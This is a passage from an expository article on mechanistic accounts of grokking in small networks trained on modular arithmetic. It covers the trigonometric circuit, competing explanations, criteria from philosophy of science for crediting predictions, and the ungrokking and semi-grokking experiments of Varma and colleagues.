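# Predictions and training changes derived from mechanistic accounts of neural network generalization

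## Grokking and the circuits said to explain it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. *Generalization* is correct performance on examples not used in training. It is the goal of training, since the answers to the training examples are already known.

Explaining why a network generalizes is harder. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a trained network's internal computation relates to its behavior. They call a part of that computation a *circuit* if it carries out an identifiable step or algorithm. A *mechanistic account* of generalization explains a network's success on new examples by its internal computation. Roughly, the network succeeds because training has built something that computes answers by a rule instead of storing them. In *Understanding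 AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask of the whole field whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The question is fair, because an explanation can be correct and still be useless. The most detailed accounts concern *grokking* in tiny networks trained on arithmetic. These networks fit their training data quickly, show no sign of generalizing for a long time, and then generalize almost perfectly.

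### Training, memorizing and the puzzle of generalization

Before training starts, researchers split the examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the network's weights, and a test set, which they use only to measure the result. For each example, the network outputs one raw score, or *logit*, per possible answer, and it predicts the answer with the highest logit. The *loss* is a single number that measures how bad the scores are and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Each training step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the training set. A network that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted, and in the extreme case it has memorized the training examples.

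The *weight norm* is the overall size of the weights, and *weight decay* is a training penalty that shrinks it. A network trained with weight decay has to get the answers right while keeping its weights small. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect on a toy problem, in which a network reads thirty binary digits and must report whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. The network first memorizes its 1,200 training sequences, with large weights on all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrinks the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy rises sharply when the last of these weights disappear.

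It is puzzling that large networks generalize, because they are also able to memorize random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, then trained the same design on the same photographs with random labels. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set. On test images, the network trained on true labels got 85.75% right and the one trained on random labels got 9.78%, which is about chance. The two networks had the same design, number of weights and training accuracy, so none of these can explain why only one generalized. Weight decay made little difference, raising test accuracy with true labels from 85.75% to 86.03%. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and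 test error when the available functions are not too flexible, but a network that can fit random labels is far too flexible for that guarantee to be informative. A common explanation is that training favors simple solutions among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects the proposed kinds of simplicity to generalization. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that there is not much of a mystery, because long-standing theoretical tools already handle a flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity.

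Training accuracy does not determine how a network generalizes. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that even networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels behave differently on unseen inputs. Examining the network's internals is a reasonable next step, and it is easiest when the network is small and the right answer is a known formula.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. Later researchers adopted modular addition as their standard example, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime p. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The table has p² entries, one for each pair (a, b). A random fraction forms the training set and the rest form the test set. The network receives every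 number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

In their most striking run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached near-perfect training accuracy in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Someone who stopped training at step 10,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorized its half of the table.

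The delay depends heavily on the settings. On a table of permutations, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data required, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. On one table, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks never generalized within their training budget, even with 95% of the entries in the training set. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the binary-digit problem and found a similar sensitivity to weight decay. With too little, the network stays with its memorized answers. With more, it groks, and with more still, the delay disappears. With too much, it learns nothing. Researchers found all of these effects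 by trial and error, without a theory of circuits.

### The trigonometric algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a grokked one-layer transformer (a small relative of the networks behind language models) that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, and it generalized after around 10,000 passes through the training set. They read the following algorithm from its weights.

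1. The network places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency: it says how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two inputs with the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching identity for the sine. The result is the point on the circle for a + b. Wrapping past 113 costs nothing extra, because a circle closes on itself.
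3. For every candidate answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.
4. It does all this at a handful of frequencies in parallel and adds up the results, which become the logits.

For example, 40 + 90 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 modulo 113. At frequency 1, the candidate 17 scores cos(2π·113/113) = 1, and the candidate 18 scores cos(2π·112/113), or about 0.998. The scores are nearly equal because neighboring numbers are only about three degrees apart on the circle. At frequency 35, neighboring numbers are almost a third of the circle apart, and 18 scores about −0.37.

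Using frequency 35 alone would also produce near-ties, but with different candidates. The candidate 59 is 42 steps from 17, and 42 steps at frequency 35 come to just over thirteen full turns. With a prime modulus, each frequency on its own gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, and changing the frequency only changes which two. Adding several waves removes the problem, because a candidate that nearly ties at one frequency lands elsewhere on the circle at the others. The last column below adds the waves for the five frequencies that this network used, with equal weights for simplicity.

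| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Sum over 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 1.4 |
| 59 | −0.69 | 0.29 | 0.998 | 0.1 |

A network could in principle widen the 0.002 gap at a single frequency by making its weights very large, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason their own networks settle on several frequencies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the scheme to several clocks that turn at different speeds and all do the same addition at once.

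### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for this circuit is fairly good. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of values into waves, to the weights that encode the input numbers. Only six of 56 possible frequencies had any noticeable size, and later parts of the network used only five of those. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a network that had memorized its answers. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency. Five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

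Deleting components is a stricter test than finding a pattern in the weights, because the network might not use that pattern. Nanda and colleagues removed every component from the logits except those at the five key frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%. In four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, they removed only the key frequencies. The loss rose to between 6.5 and 11, compared with about 4.7 for assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Each of those networks had settled on its own three or four frequencies, so the algorithm recurs across runs, but the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 are specific to one run. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same reliance on a few frequencies in networks that add modulo 31, and the trigonometric form of the logits held up under several learning rules.

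*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a different solution that networks sometimes learn for the same task. A "pizza" network averages the two input points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from where that average lies. Its score for c is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in artificial logits built from the pizza formula, so a high percentage, like the one reported earlier, does not settle which algorithm a network is running. Some input pairs do distinguish the two. For 40 + 90 at frequency 35, the extra factor is about 0.04, so that wave would add almost nothing to a pizza network's score but would contribute fully to a clock network's.

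Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that the original reading also doesn't explain how the neuron layer turns its inputs into its outputs, although it describes both. They explain this step for pizza networks, where each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total area approximates the cosine that the algorithm needs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a related explanation for a simpler two-layer network, in which single neurons are noisy but their errors cancel across the group, as in a majority vote. They also prove, for a simplified version, that frequencies compete within each neuron from the start of training. The frequency with the largest initial size and the best initial alignment between the neuron's input and output weights wins.

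### Three levels of account

Explanations of grokking vary widely in how much detail they give. Nanda and colleagues recovered a *full circuit description*, which specifies the algorithm the network runs and where its parts are located. It could be wrong about the algorithm or the location of any part.

A *two-circuit account* makes far fewer assumptions. It needs only a *memorizing circuit*, which stores the training answers, a *generalizing circuit*, which computes them by a rule that also works on new inputs, and some reason for training to favor one over the other. Nanda and colleagues explain the delay this way. Their network had memorized its training set after about 1,400 passes. The trigonometric circuit grew over the next 8,000, while test accuracy stayed low. Once complete, it did the same job with smaller weights, so weight decay removed the memorized answers and test accuracy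 jumped. This argument doesn't depend on sines and cosines. It would work for any two circuits that differ in *circuit efficiency*, the size of output a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other explicit regularization, but the million-step run in which Power and colleagues saw grokking used no weight decay.

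A *training-dynamics account* explains grokking through overall quantities, such as weight norm, logit size or the direction of the training steps, rather than through specific circuits. *Omnigrok* (2022) uses weight norm. Solutions that fit the training data exist at both large and small norms, but those that also do well on test data lie near a particular, smaller norm. A network whose weights start out too large therefore fits its training set at once but generalizes only after its weights have shrunk. This explanation doesn't require trigonometry either, and it extends beyond arithmetic. *Omnigrok* also produced a weaker form of grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, using a slightly unusual training setup.

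Credit for a prediction depends on the level of explanation it comes from. If a prediction follows from the weight norm alone, it shouldn't be credited to the trigonometric algorithm, however well supported that algorithm may be.

A mechanistic account at any level could help predict when generalization will begin, for instance through a *progress measure*, a number computed from the network's internals that tracks a circuit as it forms. It could also suggest changes to training that speed up generalization or block it, and identify unfamiliar inputs on which a network will fail before anyone has tried them. Engineers already have simpler methods for all three that don't require understanding circuits. They can watch the loss curve, try another value of weight decay, or run the network on new inputs and count the mistakes.

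## What a result must show to count in favor of a mechanistic account

Within limits, networks trained with more weight decay grok sooner. The two-circuit account explains this as the result of a stronger penalty on large weights, which should clear away the memorized answers faster. The match is weak evidence for the circuits, because researchers already knew that weight decay helped when they proposed them, and an engineer trying out settings would discover this without any theory. Six questions, asked in order, help to judge claims of this kind.

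1. Did anyone state the result before seeing the data, or at least build the account without using it?
2. Does the account entail the result, or would the opposite result have fitted just as well?
3. Does a rival account predict the same thing?
4. Which level of account does the work: the full circuit description, the two-circuit account or the training-dynamics account?
5. Does the prediction or method beat a fair *baseline*, meaning the simpler method that someone without the account would use?
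6. Did the researchers run matched controls, including runs in which the event should not happen?

### Predicting a fact and fitting one

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodation, which means fitting a fact already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute. Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the fact when the theory appeared. This standard, called *temporal novelty*, oddly makes the strength of the evidence depend on when the fact was discovered.

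In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a different test, using the orbit of Mercury as his example. Astronomers already knew that the orbit slowly turns in a way that Newton's mechanics does not easily explain. General relativity predicts this turning, although Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Philosophers call a prediction *use-novel* if it concerns a fact that the theorist did not use to build the explanation, even if people already knew that fact.

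Patrick Maher uses a coin example to argue for giving predictions extra weight. One person watches 99 tosses, reports the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, also with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Only the second has shown any sign of a reliable method. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober add that a theorist who already has all the data may fit the noise in them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare an explanation's fit to the facts it was based on to accuracy on a training set, and its success with other facts to accuracy on a test set. By the same analogy, an account of generalization can overfit the results it was based on.

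Data can strongly support a claim that was derived from them. In Deborah Mayo's example, a teacher calculates a class's average test score from the students' scores, which support the result about as strongly as data can support any claim. John Maynard Keynes thought timing was a distraction, because people who propose a theory before the data arrive usually have independent reasons for it, and those reasons provide the extra support. Jarrett Leplin objects specifically to use-novelty, arguing that a theorist's knowledge and intentions shouldn't affect how good the evidence is.

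John Worrall largely avoids this last problem by asking whether scientists needed the fact to construct the theory. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of each color. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark fringes it makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes then do not support the wave theory itself, because they only supply a number that the theory left unspecified. Once that number is fixed, the theory makes a real prediction about the pattern from a single slit. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that even Maher's example does not show that the order in which theory and evidence arrive is scientifically important.

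The trigonometric algorithm does not specify its frequencies in advance. Nanda and colleagues read the five key frequencies off their trained network, so those particular numbers don't count in the algorithm's favor. The damage that followed when they deleted the key frequencies in other networks does count, because the frequencies can be found without knowing the damage. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), by contrast, introduces a measure of generalization with an adjustable parameter, reports the measure at the parameter value that gives the highest correlation, and concludes that the measure outperforms others. Some of that advantage may come from the choice of value.

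Use-novelty is enough in principle, but outsiders can rarely check what a researcher had in mind, so a dated public forecast is easier to trust. Passing off a known result as a prediction is serious, and *State of the field* quotes a source that compares it to fabricating data.

### Entailment and rivals

A result does not support an account that would have fit every other possible result equally well. The basic two-circuit account implies that generalization can come long after memorization, but it does not predict how long, so it fits a short delay as well as a very long one. With an added assumption about how circuit efficiency changes with the amount of data, it makes further predictions, including *ungrokking*, in which a network that already generalizes goes back to memorizing when training continues on too few examples.

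The physicist David Deutsch recommends explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that they can't easily be adjusted to fit a result they failed to predict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a score, log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if explanation E is true and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score. Suppose a network fails to grok when an explanation predicts it will, and a researcher adds "unless the learning rate is low". The exception improves the fit but makes the explanation more complex, and it is worthwhile only if it accounts for more than that one failure.

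Even if an account strictly entails a result, the result may not favor that account over another. Alan Musgrave proposed that a prediction is novel only if the best available rival does not also make it. Mayo asks whether the hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false. Circuit research has produced such rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount that Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for the same model that cannot both be right. A result that both mechanisms entail cannot help us choose between them. The clock and pizza algorithms pose the same problem, but inputs such as 40 + 90 can distinguish them.

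### Credit goes to the least detailed account that suffices

A full circuit description is often presented together with a story about weight decay, but evidence for the story need not support the circuit description. The philosopher Marc Lange explains that some theories are *arbitrary conjunctions*, like "the sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number", where support for one half gives no support to the other. Suppose an account says that the network adds with cosines and that weight decay removes whichever solution needs larger weights. Faster grokking under stronger weight decay bears only on the second claim.

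Philosophers disagree about whether more detail makes an explanation better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports Sober's view that extra low-level detail never detracts from an explanation and at worst "explains too much". It also describes magnets and fluids, which behave alike near their critical points despite having very different microscopic parts. Physicists explain this similarity by showing that most of the detail makes no difference. A result can simply be credited to the least detailed account that entails it. One check is to repeat the experiment on a task that has no trigonometric solution, such as the film reviews in *Omnigrok*. If the effect is still there, the prediction did not depend on trigonometry.

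### What a successful intervention shows

Many of the claimed benefits of mechanistic accounts are changes to training, and the natural framework for judging these is James Woodward's interventionist view of explanation. On this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, provided the intervention affects E only through C, as in a well-run randomized experiment. A good explanation lets people work out how E would have differed if C had been different. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

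Such relationships can hold over only a limited range. For example, more weight decay speeds up grokking only up to a point.

Deleting a few frequencies from a network's output comes fairly close to Woodward's ideal, but raising weight decay does not, because it acts on every weight at every step and could affect generalization in ways unrelated to competing circuits. If a training change inspired by an account works, that result shows only that the change works. To support the account, researchers also need to measure the proposed mechanism and show either that blocking it removes the benefit or that changing it in another way has the same effect.

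A training method can succeed even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as research on *sharpness* shows. Sharpness is the amount by which the training loss rises when someone slightly disturbs a network's weights. A training method that explicitly seeks low sharpness typically improves test accuracy, but that doesn't establish that low sharpness explains good generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on modern image and language models and found that sharpness mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. Among 56 image classifiers trained from scratch on a large photograph collection, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.

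In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a quantity can be worth penalizing during training and still be a poor guide to which trained networks generalize. Their example is weight norm. In many networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the norm but none of the outputs, so generalization stays the same.

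### Baselines for ordinary generalization

The most common baseline is a sweep over *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose before training. Engineers train networks under many settings and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. For forecasts, they can fit a curve to the loss so far and extend it. Extending a flat accuracy curve would have missed the late rise in test accuracy in the million-step run of Power and colleagues, so test accuracy alone is too weak a baseline. In a fair comparison, the baseline gets the same computing budget and tuning effort as the mechanistic method, and the same information, including the test loss and the record of earlier runs.

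Statistical measures, a third option, use a network's weights and training data to estimate how well it will generalize, without test examples or circuits. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), the largest early comparison, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. Its main experiment varied seven hyperparameters with three values each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network at the same low training loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted generalization.

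Jiang and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked the networks by the gap between training and test error. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means a reversed ranking. Ranking all the networks together can be misleading, because a measure that reflected only the number of layers and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single hyperparameter and averaged the results, which cuts that measure's score to 0.11.

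The table gives these single-hyperparameter scores. The "usual rule" column gives the scores for ranking networks by common practical belief, such as the belief that networks trained with larger learning rates generalize better. The sharpness measure scales the disturbance of each weight to that weight's size. The path norm combines the weights along every route from input to output.

| What varied | Usual rule | Sharpness | Path norm | Weight norm |
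|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (randomly disabling units in training) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.27 | −0.52 |
| Number of layers | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Examples per training step | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Width of layers | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.18 | −0.17 |
| Optimizer (the rule for updating weights) | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

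Sharpness did well, with an average of 0.52, slightly above the 0.49 that Jiang and colleagues obtained by ranking networks on their true gaps with a little random noise added. Weight norm averaged only 0.05. A measure built from the largest stretching factor of each layer averaged −0.43, so the networks it rated as more complex tended to generalize better. But the usual rules averaged 0.59 over the seven rows, so by this average even a strong statistical measure did not beat common practice. Jiang and colleagues do not report that average because they treat each rule as a separate measure, but an engineer who changes one setting knows which rule applies.

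Later work made the measures look less reliable. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) object to averaging because a theory should hold under all the conditions it claims to cover. They instead scored 24 measures by their worst case, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. None did better than chance, because every measure always got the direction of the effect wrong for at least one change of setting. Most measures did handle changes in the amount of training data well.

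Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, found that the path norm can change drastically while test error barely changes. With one optimizer, the norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With another optimizer at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and rose and fell. A measure with a better reputation had nearly the same values for three image datasets of very different difficulty. A measure based on the functions a network can compute, rather than on its trained weights, did track difficulty. But by design it does not depend on most training choices, so it can't be used to tell which of them help.

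Cheng and colleagues are more optimistic about using two measures together. They compared pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalization gap. For one design, with weight norm as the measure of complexity, the error rate was 49.5% when they measured sharpness with vanishingly small disturbances and 3.4% with larger ones. For another design, even a combination of measures that did well elsewhere was wrong 31.3% of the time. A mechanistic account that claims to predict ordinary generalization therefore has to beat baselines that are decent in familiar conditions but unreliable outside them.

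### Controls and runs where nothing should happen

A control run should have the same data, initial weights and training length as the run under test, and differ only in the change being tested. For a forecast, the most informative controls are runs in which the predicted event never happens, such as those with too little weight decay. If an internal measurement rises in those runs too, it produces false alarms, which researchers will miss if they study only runs in which the event happens.

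Searching through many measurements makes chance correlations more likely. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. A researcher who tracks hundreds of quantities inside a network and reports the one that rose just before generalization has the same problem until that quantity rises just before generalization in new runs too.

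### A grading scale

The answers to the six questions reduce to four grades.

| Grade | What the account contributed |
|---|---|
| A | An advance prediction, specific to the account, that beat a fair baseline |
| B | An advance prediction that did not beat a baseline, or that nobody compared with one |
| C | An explanation after the fact |
| D | Nothing to the discovery, because researchers found the method without the account |

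"Advance" predictions include public forecasts and use-novel predictions, which concern results that were not used to build the account. If a simpler account entails the same result, the grade goes to that account. A result without matched controls gets a B at most. Failed predictions get no grade but count against the account that made them.

The claim that more weight decay speeds up grokking is weak evidence for the two-circuit explanation. Power and colleagues reported the benefits of weight decay in 2022, a year before Nanda and colleagues published their circuits. Weight decay is also part of the two-circuit explanation, so it is hard to argue that the explanation was developed independently of that finding. The explanation implies the direction of the effect but not its size. *Omnigrok*'s explanation in terms of weight norm implies the same direction without any circuits, and an ordinary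 sweep would find the effect. The practical advice gets a D, while the explanation of why it works gets a C, which should be credited to the training-dynamics account. An A would require predicting how much sooner a network will generalize at an untried level of weight decay, more accurately than a curve drawn through a few earlier runs.

### The complaint that circuit studies only describe

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* that existing studies of grokking are "primarily descriptive rather than predictive". They object that circuit analyses are specific to one task, carry over poorly to other network designs and don't explain when or why grokking occurs. The criticism is largely fair about timing. A full circuit description usually covers a network that has finished training, and knowing that it adds with cosines isn't enough to predict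 when a network will start doing so during training.

Their own evidence has a similar limitation. They measured the complexity of the patterns in a network's weights and found that it dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network began to generalize. A drop that coincides with generalization does not predict it in advance, so this evidence also gets a C.

The best reply is that a causal description predicts different things. From the trigonometric algorithm, one can work out which deletions will ruin a network's answers and which inputs will distinguish the "clock" algorithm from the "pizza" algorithm, neither of which can be worked out from a loss curve. Predictive accuracy also can't be the only standard. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that error on held-out examples is a very precise estimate of how well a network generalizes but almost empty as a theory, because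 researchers have to measure it again for every network. A theory has to give up some precision to cover cases that nobody has measured.

This reply justifies studying circuits but does not supply the missing forecasts of when generalization begins. Interpretability researchers increasingly accept that they should make testable claims of some kind. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable findings, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi include testable predictions in their definition of a valid mechanistic explanation.

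## Deriving predictions from competition between two circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used the two-circuit account to predict how networks trained on different amounts of data would behave, then tested the predictions experimentally. The paper is a prominent counterexample to the complaint that circuit studies only describe. Two of the predicted behaviors, *ungrokking* and *semi-grokking*, were new as far as they knew.

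### The loss and the three ingredients

Training in their setting lowers the sum of two terms:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · P²

P is the weight norm and α is the strength of weight decay. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over the training examples. The probability of each answer is exp(its logit) divided by the sum of exp(logit) over all answers.

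A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up all its logits. If there are 113 possible answers and the correct one has a logit of 5 while the rest have 0, the correct answer gets a probability of 57% and the loss is 0.56. Doubling the logit to 10 raises the probability to 99.5% and cuts the loss to 0.005. But larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles where the two effects balance.

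Shifting output to a more efficient circuit therefore lowers the total loss, even when training accuracy is already perfect. Varma and colleagues explain grokking with three ingredients:

1. Besides the memorizing circuit, there is a generalizing circuit that also fits the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit is learned more slowly.

To check that these are enough, Varma and colleagues built a toy system out of two lookup tables. Both tables give the right answer for every training input. On test inputs, one still gives the right answer, while the other gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The system's output is a weighted sum of the two, and training adjusts only the weights. Each weight is a product of two factors, and each factor grows at a rate proportional to the other, so the weight of a table with a tiny starting factor grows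 very slowly at first. They set the norm of each table by hand.

| Version | Norm of generalizing table | Norm of memorizing table | Starting factor of generalizing table | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Falls late |
| Generalizing table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | Stays high |
| Equal learning speed | 1 | 2 | 1 | Falls along with training loss |

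In the first version, the memorizing table grows first. The generalizing table becomes noticeable by about step 2,500 and then replaces the memorizing table, while the total norm falls. The remaining case has no generalizing table and needs no simulation, because nothing in the system could answer test inputs correctly.

The simulation shows that the ingredients can produce grokking, but it doesn't show that real networks contain them. It also doesn't explain why a real generalizing circuit should be slower to learn, which Varma and colleagues leave as an open question.

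### The critical dataset size

The relative efficiency of the two circuits depends on the amount of training data. Suppose a trained network receives one more training example. If it already answers correctly, its weights don't need to change. If it doesn't, it needs a larger weight norm to fit the example. A generalizing circuit already answers new examples correctly, while a memorizing circuit almost never does, so memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows and generalizing does not. Memorizing four or five examples presumably takes very little norm, so the two circuits become equally efficient at some larger dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*.

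As an invented example, suppose the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce logits of a certain size, however many examples there are, and the memorizing circuit needs 0.03 per example. With 500 examples, the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 15, which is less than the generalizing circuit needs. With 3,000 examples, it needs 90, three times as much as the generalizing circuit. The two circuits need the same norm at 1,000 examples.

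The strength of weight decay drops out of this calculation. With D examples, memorizing has the smaller penalty when

(α/2) · (0.03 D)² < (α/2) · 30²

Dividing both sides by α/2 leaves D < 1,000. Stronger weight decay raises both penalties in the same proportion, so it may change how fast the network switches but not which circuit has the smaller penalty.

The cancellation tacitly assumes that both circuits' norms scale with their logits in the same way, because weight decay also affects how large the logits are when training settles. The toy system guarantees this by making every norm follow the same power law, but real networks may not follow it. In replies to readers of a forum post also called *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, a member of the team wrote that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict the power law, and that their quantitative predictions "fell pretty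 flat". Whether weight decay moves the threshold in a real network was therefore an open question.

### Four predictions and their results

The main experiments trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, the same architecture and task that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Varma and colleagues first tested the claim about efficiency. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorize, and on large datasets to get networks that only generalize. In the generalizing networks, they checked that the trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. As they added data, the memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce logits of a given size, but the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting weights.

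Their second prediction was ungrokking. A network that has generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size, where memorizing is more efficient. To test this, they trained a network on all the pairs until it generalized perfectly, continued training on a small subset, and measured its final test accuracy. As they reduced the subset, final accuracy dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero. In a more detailed set of runs, with ten random seeds at each of seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples, some networks with 800 to 1,000 examples ended at around 70% accuracy.

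The third prediction was that weight decay would not affect this result, and the accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine more tasks, involving modular arithmetic and permutations. Networks ungrokked on many of them, and for most tasks weight decay did not affect where the drop occurred.

Semi-grokking, the fourth, is delayed generalization that stops partway. Whether it should happen depends on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. If doubling the weights multiplies the output by four or more, the solution with the smallest total weight norm uses only the more efficient circuit, and each run either groks or doesn't. If doubling the weights multiplies the output by less than four, a mixture of the two circuits has a smaller norm. In the toy system, for instance, if one table has twice the norm of the other, the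 formula gives it one eighth of the other's weight. Near the critical size the two shares are about equal, and test accuracy should end up at an intermediate level.

To look for semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed it at the end of training, and the run they present in detail reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalized fully. One run with 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for ten million passes and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the six would have reached full accuracy with more training, so semi-grokking may often be a long pause rather than a final state.

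### What the theory entailed and what it only allowed

Ungrokking follows from the theory if memorizing is more efficient on small datasets and training finds the more efficient circuit. Its independence from weight decay also follows, given the added assumption about how norms grow. Varma and colleagues say that semi-grokking is "not strictly implied", and its complete absence would have fitted the theory just as well. The six runs show whether semi-grokking occurs in these networks, but they are weak evidence for the theory.

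The theory also doesn't predict the dataset size at which the change happens, as Varma confirmed on the podcast AXRP (2024). The experiments even cast doubt on there being a single threshold. Ungrokking runs ended at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to end at the same accuracy. If only efficiency mattered, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

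Varma and colleagues acknowledge that ungrokking is a special case of *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of networks to lose an old skill when they learn a new one. Catastrophic forgetting usually involves new training examples, whereas they only removed old ones. They also predicted a sharp threshold and no effect of weight decay, neither of which follows from the general observation that networks forget.

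These predictions did not follow from the rival explanations of the time, which are discussed in the forum replies under *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. One explanation held that a network groks when it finds a good representation of the numbers, but a grokked network already has one and should keep it. Another held that training wanders at random among solutions until it finds one that generalizes, but then it could also wander away from that solution when the dataset stays the same. The team often trained grokked networks for much longer than they had taken to grok, and those networks kept their accuracy. This shows that removing data, and not just further training, caused the drop in accuracy.

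Varma and colleagues used the trigonometric algorithm only to identify generalizing networks when they measured efficiency. Their predictions don't depend on it, as the permutation tasks confirm, so the two-circuit account deserves the credit for them.

### Grokking without weight decay

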